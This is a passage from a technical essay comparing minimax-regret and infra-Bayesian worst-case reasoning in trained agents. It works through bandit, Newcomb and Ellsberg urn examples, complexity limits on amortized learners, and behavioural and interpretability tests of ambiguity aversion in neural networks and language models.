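Now suppose the agent pulls arm 1 with probability x. Its regret is highest in one of two corners of the permitted range. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, it loses 0.3 whenever it pulls arm 2. If they are 0.3 and 0.8, it loses 0.5 whenever it pulls arm 1. The larger of the two expected losses is smallest where they are equal:

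$$0.3(1-x)=0.5x \quad\Rightarrow\quad x=0.375$$

| Rule | Probability of pulling arm 1 | Guaranteed average reward | Largest regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Minimax regret | 0.375 | 0.3625 | 0.1875 |

The difference grows if the probabilities stay fixed during an episode. A minimax-regret student then has a reason to try both arms and keep the better one. A maximin student with only the broad hypothesis still never pulls arm 1, since each pull loses 0.1 in the worst environment.

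The two rules are closer in form than these numbers suggest. We can give each level θ an affine measure with scale 1 and the offset

$$b_\theta = C-\max_{\pi'}U_\theta(\pi')$$

where C is the highest of the best achievable returns across all levels. The lowest value of a policy over this set is then

$$\min_\theta\big[U_\theta(\pi)+b_\theta\big]=C-\max_\theta\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta)$$

so maximising the lower expectation is the same as minimising the largest regret. In the payoff table from the first section, the offsets are 0 for level 1 and 0.6 for level 2. Policy A is then worth 0.4, B 0.6 and C 0.65, and the choice is C, as it was under minimax regret.

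A minimax-regret network therefore follows a plan that is optimal by the infra-Bayesian rule for a suitable set of affine measures. But the offsets in these measures come from the best achievable return on each level, not from branches that an observation has excluded. They change whenever the rewards change, so this set, unlike a credal set, is not a claim about the world that can be true or false.

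Training on return instead would bring back the problem of unsolvable mazes. The prior gives some protection, because a hypothesis that contains only unsolvable mazes adds the same constant to every policy's total. It wastes training episodes but does not change which policy is best. A hypothesis that contains many solvable mazes and one unsolvable one is worse, because the adversary will always pick the unsolvable maze and the solvable ones will have no effect on training. The designer would have to define the hypotheses so that they contain only solvable mazes.

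### What the adversary can build

The hypothesis "every second observation is a 0" admits every environment with that property, however complex, but a training adversary can use only environments it can simulate. This looks like a weaker form of the realizability assumption. If the adversary finds the distribution under which the policy does worst, the policy does at least as well under every other member of the credal set, including members nobody could simulate. In the interval bandit, an adversary that used only the probabilities 0.3 and 0.4 would still produce a policy that earns at least 0.4 per pull throughout the permitted range.

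The developer therefore has to assume that the adversary can build an environment at least as bad for the policy as the true one, which need not appear in training. This assumption is easier to satisfy than realizability but hard to check, because a search that has found nothing worse may have missed the worst case.

Even a perfect adversary can leave much of the policy's behaviour undetermined. Suppose a delivery robot loses 10 on every day that its usual road is blocked, and can choose to pay a useless toll of 1. Its only hypothesis leaves the blockages unconstrained, so the adversary blocks the road every day. A policy that pays the toll after every clear day is still optimal, because the adversary would have to give up a loss of 10 to cause a loss of 1. The robot never experiences a clear day in training and may behave foolishly when one comes. This resembles regret stagnation, and an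 agent that computed the infra-Bayesian rule explicitly could behave the same way. Adding a second hypothesis, under which at least half of the days are clear, would force the adversary to include clear days and the network to learn what to do on them.

### Environments that respond to the policy

Infra-Bayesianism can represent a predictor that responds to the agent's policy, like the one in Newcomb's problem. A maze does not depend on what the student would have done elsewhere, so ordinary environment design gives the network no experience of being predicted.

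A developer could add such experience by letting the simulator query the network. Grau-Moya and colleagues did something similar in their experiments on risk, where outcome probabilities depended on the agent's own value estimates. They call the agent embodied in this setting because its estimates are part of the environment.

The training algorithm also affects which policy a network learns. In Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds up to $10 and the transparent one holds $1. If the predictor is 90% accurate, an agent that always takes only the opaque box averages $9, and one that always takes both averages $2. But standard policy-gradient training compares the rewards of actions while holding the environment fixed. Taking both boxes earns $1 more whatever the opaque box contains, so every update makes taking both more likely, and the network ends up averaging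 $2.

Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by James Bell and colleagues that explains the pattern. Agents that learn action values in such environments can converge only to ratifiable policies, meaning ones they have no reason to change once the environment has responded to them. Taking only the opaque box is not ratifiable, because once the predictor has filled it, the agent would gain by taking both boxes.

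The best policy is sometimes ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities and dies if Death has predicted the choice. If Death knows the traveller's probabilities but not the final choice, the best policy is to pick each city half the time. Ordinary training can find this policy, because favouring one city makes it more dangerous and pushes the traveller back towards the other. For Newcomb's problem, a developer could use a method that changes the weights slightly and compares whole policies by their total returns. Such a method would move towards leaving the transparent box, because raising the probability of leaving it from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the average reward from $5.50 to $6.20.

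### What amortization cannot remove

Complexity theory limits how far amortization can remove the hardness that Kosoy and Pathak found in robust bandits.

The class P/poly contains every problem that circuits of polynomial size can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length and no limit on the effort needed to find the circuits. A trained network is such a circuit, and training is how it is found. If, for every problem size, some network of polynomial size could find the best arm in every robust bandit whose arms form a cube, these networks would solve MAX-CUT on every graph. All of NP would then lie in P/poly. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes above NP, to its second level, which most complexity theorists think unlikely. A network could not memorise the answers either, because there are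 more than 10^368 ways to link 50 nodes.

The argument does not apply to a single fixed problem. If a network only ever has to act in one robust bandit, a very long search before deployment can find the best arm, and the weights can store it for every later use. In the case that is hard only for learners, however, the adversary shows the learner a graph in every round, so the learner receives the hard problem as an observation after training.

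Kosoy and Pathak's definition of an efficient learner also requires regret to grow no faster than a polynomial in the problem's size times T raised to a power below 1. Without this bound, a learner could qualify as efficient by postponing slow computations until the history is so long that they take only polynomial time relative to its length. Its average regret would still go to zero, but only after an impractically long time.

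These limits concern networks that must succeed on every instance. Many instances may be easy, and restricting the adversary can make hard problems tractable. Kosoy and Pathak discuss smoothed adversaries, which cannot make any outcome more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under a fixed reference distribution. The distributions that satisfy this limit form a credal set. With σ = 0.05 the limit is a factor of 20, the same as when a network trains on the worst 5% of its tasks. Earlier research found efficient online learners against such adversaries, given a fast solver for the underlying optimisation problem. In those results the learner is given the credal set at the start, whereas in a robust bandit it has to learn it.

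An adversary that maximises true regret may also seek out instances that no network can handle. It could show the student the product of two very large primes and reward it for entering one of them. Multiplying the primes is easy, but if they are large enough, no known method can recover them in a reasonable time. The best policy for that level enters the right number, so regret stays at its maximum and the adversary has no incentive to choose other levels. The level contains all the information the student needs, and the obstacle is computation. PLR's usual scoring methods would give this level a low score because the student has never solved it, but they give hard solvable mazes low scores for the same reason.

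### Why behaviour alone rarely settles the matter

Suppose a network has reached the optimum of the two-layer protocol. Where the minimax theorem applies, the network is playing a best response to the adversary's final choices, one distribution for each hypothesis. Weighting these distributions by the prior gives a single ordinary distribution:

$$\mu^* = \sum_h \zeta(h)\,\mu_h^*$$

The network's policy is Bayes-optimal for μ*, so an observer cannot tell from its actions whether it has hedged over sets of distributions or updated an ordinary prior.

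The two coin hypotheses from the section on infra-Bayesianism are an example. They are equally likely, and one puts the probability of heads at 0.2 to 0.4, the other at 0.6 to 0.9. The network bets on every flip of one coin and wins 1 each time it is right. The adversary makes the flips as hard to predict as it can, choosing 0.4 under the first hypothesis and 0.6 under the second. The network's best response is to bet on whichever side has come up more often, which is also what a Bayesian who considers biases of 0.4 and 0.6 equally likely would do.

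The same overlap occurs in Aryal and colleagues' interval and trap bandits, where a Bayesian with a suitable prior makes the same choices as the infra-Bayesian agent. In the trap bandit, every policy does at least as badly in the risky world as in the safe one, because a loss of 1,000 outweighs anything the agent could earn in the rest of the run. An adversary choosing between the worlds would always pick the risky one, and a network trained against it would be Bayes-optimal for a prior that puts all its probability on the risky world.

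A worst-case policy differs from a Bayesian one in that its apparent prior changes with the payoffs. A Bayesian's beliefs about an urn, for example, do not depend on which colour wins. Useful tests therefore change only the payoffs and compare the choices of one network that can observe them. Comparing networks trained separately on different payoffs would show only that training had adapted each network to its own payoffs.

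### Swapping the payoffs

Ellsberg's two urns provide the simplest test of this kind. An agent chooses between urn I, which holds an even mix of red and black balls, and urn II, whose mix is unknown, first for a bet on red and then for a bet on black. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that a prior that makes red unlikely in urn II can explain why the agent avoids that urn when betting on red, but the same prior should make urn II attractive when betting on black.

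With equal prizes, a Bayesian who thinks red and black equally likely in urn II is indifferent, and could choose urn I both times just to break ties. Reducing the prize on urn I removes this explanation. If urn I pays $95 and urn II pays $100, a bet on urn I is worth $47.50, but under any prior at least one of the two bets on urn II is worth $50 or more. An agent that still chooses urn I for both colours therefore cannot have a fixed prior over urn II. An agent with the credal set from the earlier example values each bet on urn II at $40, so it will keep choosing urn I until that urn's prize falls to $80. The prize at which the agent switches measures the width of its credal set.

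The order of events in training affects what this test can detect. If the adversary fills urn II before a fair coin toss decides the winning colour, a network that always chooses urn II wins half the time whatever the mix, for an expected $50. Even a perfect worst-case policy therefore prefers urn II. The same happens if the agent makes both bets in one episode, since exactly one of the two colours comes up on each draw. A trained network will avoid urn II for both colours only if the adversary chose the mix after the winning colour was known. The test would then detect a prior that depends on the payoffs, but an ordinary Bayesian who suspected someone had rigged the urn would also have such a prior.

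### Varying a prize that is already lost

A sharper test is whether the agent's choice depends on payoffs in branches it has ruled out. In the urn with red, black and yellow balls, let a yellow ball pay z, a correct bet on red pay r, and a correct bet on black pay 1. The agent sees z and r at the start, learns that the ball is not yellow, and then bets. For a Bayesian with a fixed prior, z doesn't affect the bet, because the agent can no longer win it.

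For a worst-case policy z matters a great deal. If the policy bets black with probability m, its value in advance is

$$V(m,q) = (m-z)\,q+(1-m)\tfrac r3+\tfrac{2z}3$$

If m is below z, the worst case is q = 2/3, and raising m increases the value as long as r is less than 2. If m is above z, the worst case is q = 0, and raising m lowers the value. The best policy is therefore to bet black with probability z, for any r between 0 and 2. The value then does not depend on q, because the chance of winning on black offsets the chance of losing the yellow prize.

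The table compares this policy with a Bayesian who expects a third of the balls to be black.

| Prize for yellow | Prize for red | Worst-case policy | Bayesian policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Black 20% of the time | Black |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | Black 20% of the time | Red |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | Black 80% of the time | Black |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | Black 80% of the time | Red |

The worst-case policy responds to the lost prize but not to the prize for red, and the Bayesian does the reverse. A Bayesian with a suitable belief about how q depends on the prizes could imitate the worst-case policy, but only if it were indifferent in every row and happened to randomise with the right probability. Again, the adversary in training would have to choose q after the prizes were fixed. Testing the network on prizes absent from training would show whether it had learned the general rule or only a list of cases.

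Passing the test would require accurate randomisation, which ordinary training may not produce. At the equilibrium, red and black are equally good bets, so only the adversary's reaction keeps the network from drifting towards one of them. A network might fail because its adversary reacted too slowly during training, so a failure would be weaker evidence than a success.

### Looking inside the network

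Mikulik and colleagues' simulation test translates between a network's memory and the state of a reference agent. The test could also use an infra-Bayesian reference agent. In the urn, that agent's state after "not yellow" consists of two affine measures. One has weight 1/3 on red, none on black, and an offset of 2z/3. The other has weight 1/3 on red, 2/3 on black, and no offset.

This urn is too simple for a convincing result. The offset depends only on z, which the network has just observed, so a flexible map could recover it from almost any memory, including that of an untrained network. A network that has learned to bet black with probability z also does not need two affine measures, so it could behave perfectly and still fail the translation back from the reference agent.

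A better task would have several observations, each ruling out some branches. The offset would then depend on what the policy would have earned in those branches, which never appears in the observations. Researchers could look for it in the network's memory with a linear map, as in the work on belief states in transformers, and then alter that part of the memory to see whether the network's bets change as the reference agent's would.

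The most informative control would be a second network trained on a frozen copy of the adversary's final distribution, where ordinary Bayesian beliefs are enough. If the offset were equally easy to read from both networks' memories, it would not be evidence of worst-case structure. No published study seems to have run such a test. Even a clear negative result would not undermine the behavioural argument, because a network can follow a plan fixed in advance without storing the justification for it.

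### Ambiguity attitudes of language models

Researchers have already tested language models on ambiguous gambles by describing an urn in the prompt. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from four families on sixteen questions from the psychology literature, including Ellsberg's, and collected 100 answers per question from each model. On questions about preferences, larger and newer models gave more human-like answers, which violate expected utility. Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly gave the human answer to five of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Opus to four, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to three each. On questions about probability and evidence, the larger models were mostly rational.

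These models are all old now, and the pooled results do not isolate ambiguity. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may explain the human-like preferences. Telling the models to think like a rational investor raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by only about four percentage points.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, isolated the attitude more directly. They asked Qwen3, a small open model that reasons before answering, to choose between a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning and one with unknown odds, and they report near-complete ambiguity aversion. When the odds were known, the model followed expected value closely, treated probabilities almost linearly and showed little loss aversion. Maximin over a credal set would produce this combination, since it differs from expected value only where the probabilities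 are unknown.

However, the two gambles had the same expected value, so an agent with an even prior would have been indifferent. Consistently choosing the known odds could just be how Qwen3 breaks ties. A smaller prize on the known gamble would show whether Qwen3 would give up expected value to avoid the unknown one.

Qwen3's ambiguity aversion was also easy to shift. In people, sadness tends to weaken ambiguity aversion. Prompting Qwen3 to act sad slightly strengthened its aversion, while adding a "sadness" direction to its activations weakened it, especially at high stakes. A fixed credal set would not predict either change.

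Other studies raise doubts about how stable such choices are. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs*, report unstable decisions when words such as "maybe" express the uncertainty. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* describes a test of GPT-4o on 30 urn gambles, with prizes from $0 to $3 and three levels of ambiguity. The test measured how closely the choices followed subjective expected utility, the standard theory in which an agent has a single prior. As the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output, increased, GPT-4o followed the theory less closely. Helzner (2026), in *From Insurance to Urns*, reports the same pattern for GPT-4o, but not for Claude, in an earlier task about insurance claims. How closely a model follows expected utility is not a measure of ambiguity aversion, because noise alone can make its choices depart from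 the theory.

The human benchmark is less uniform than Ellsberg's example suggests. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) tested the full set of axioms behind subjective expected utility in laboratory experiments. People's choices were as consistent with expected utility when the probabilities were unknown as when they were known. Still, the unknown case left more room for theories other than expected utility, and individuals varied widely.

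Language models are also trained on a lot of text about Ellsberg's paradox, so when one avoids the unknown urn, imitation is a simpler explanation than implicit worst-case reasoning. The test with the yellow prize would be harder to pass by imitation, because a model that had only learned the usual human answer would have no reason to bet black 80% of the time when yellow pays 0.8 and 20% of the time when it pays 0.2.
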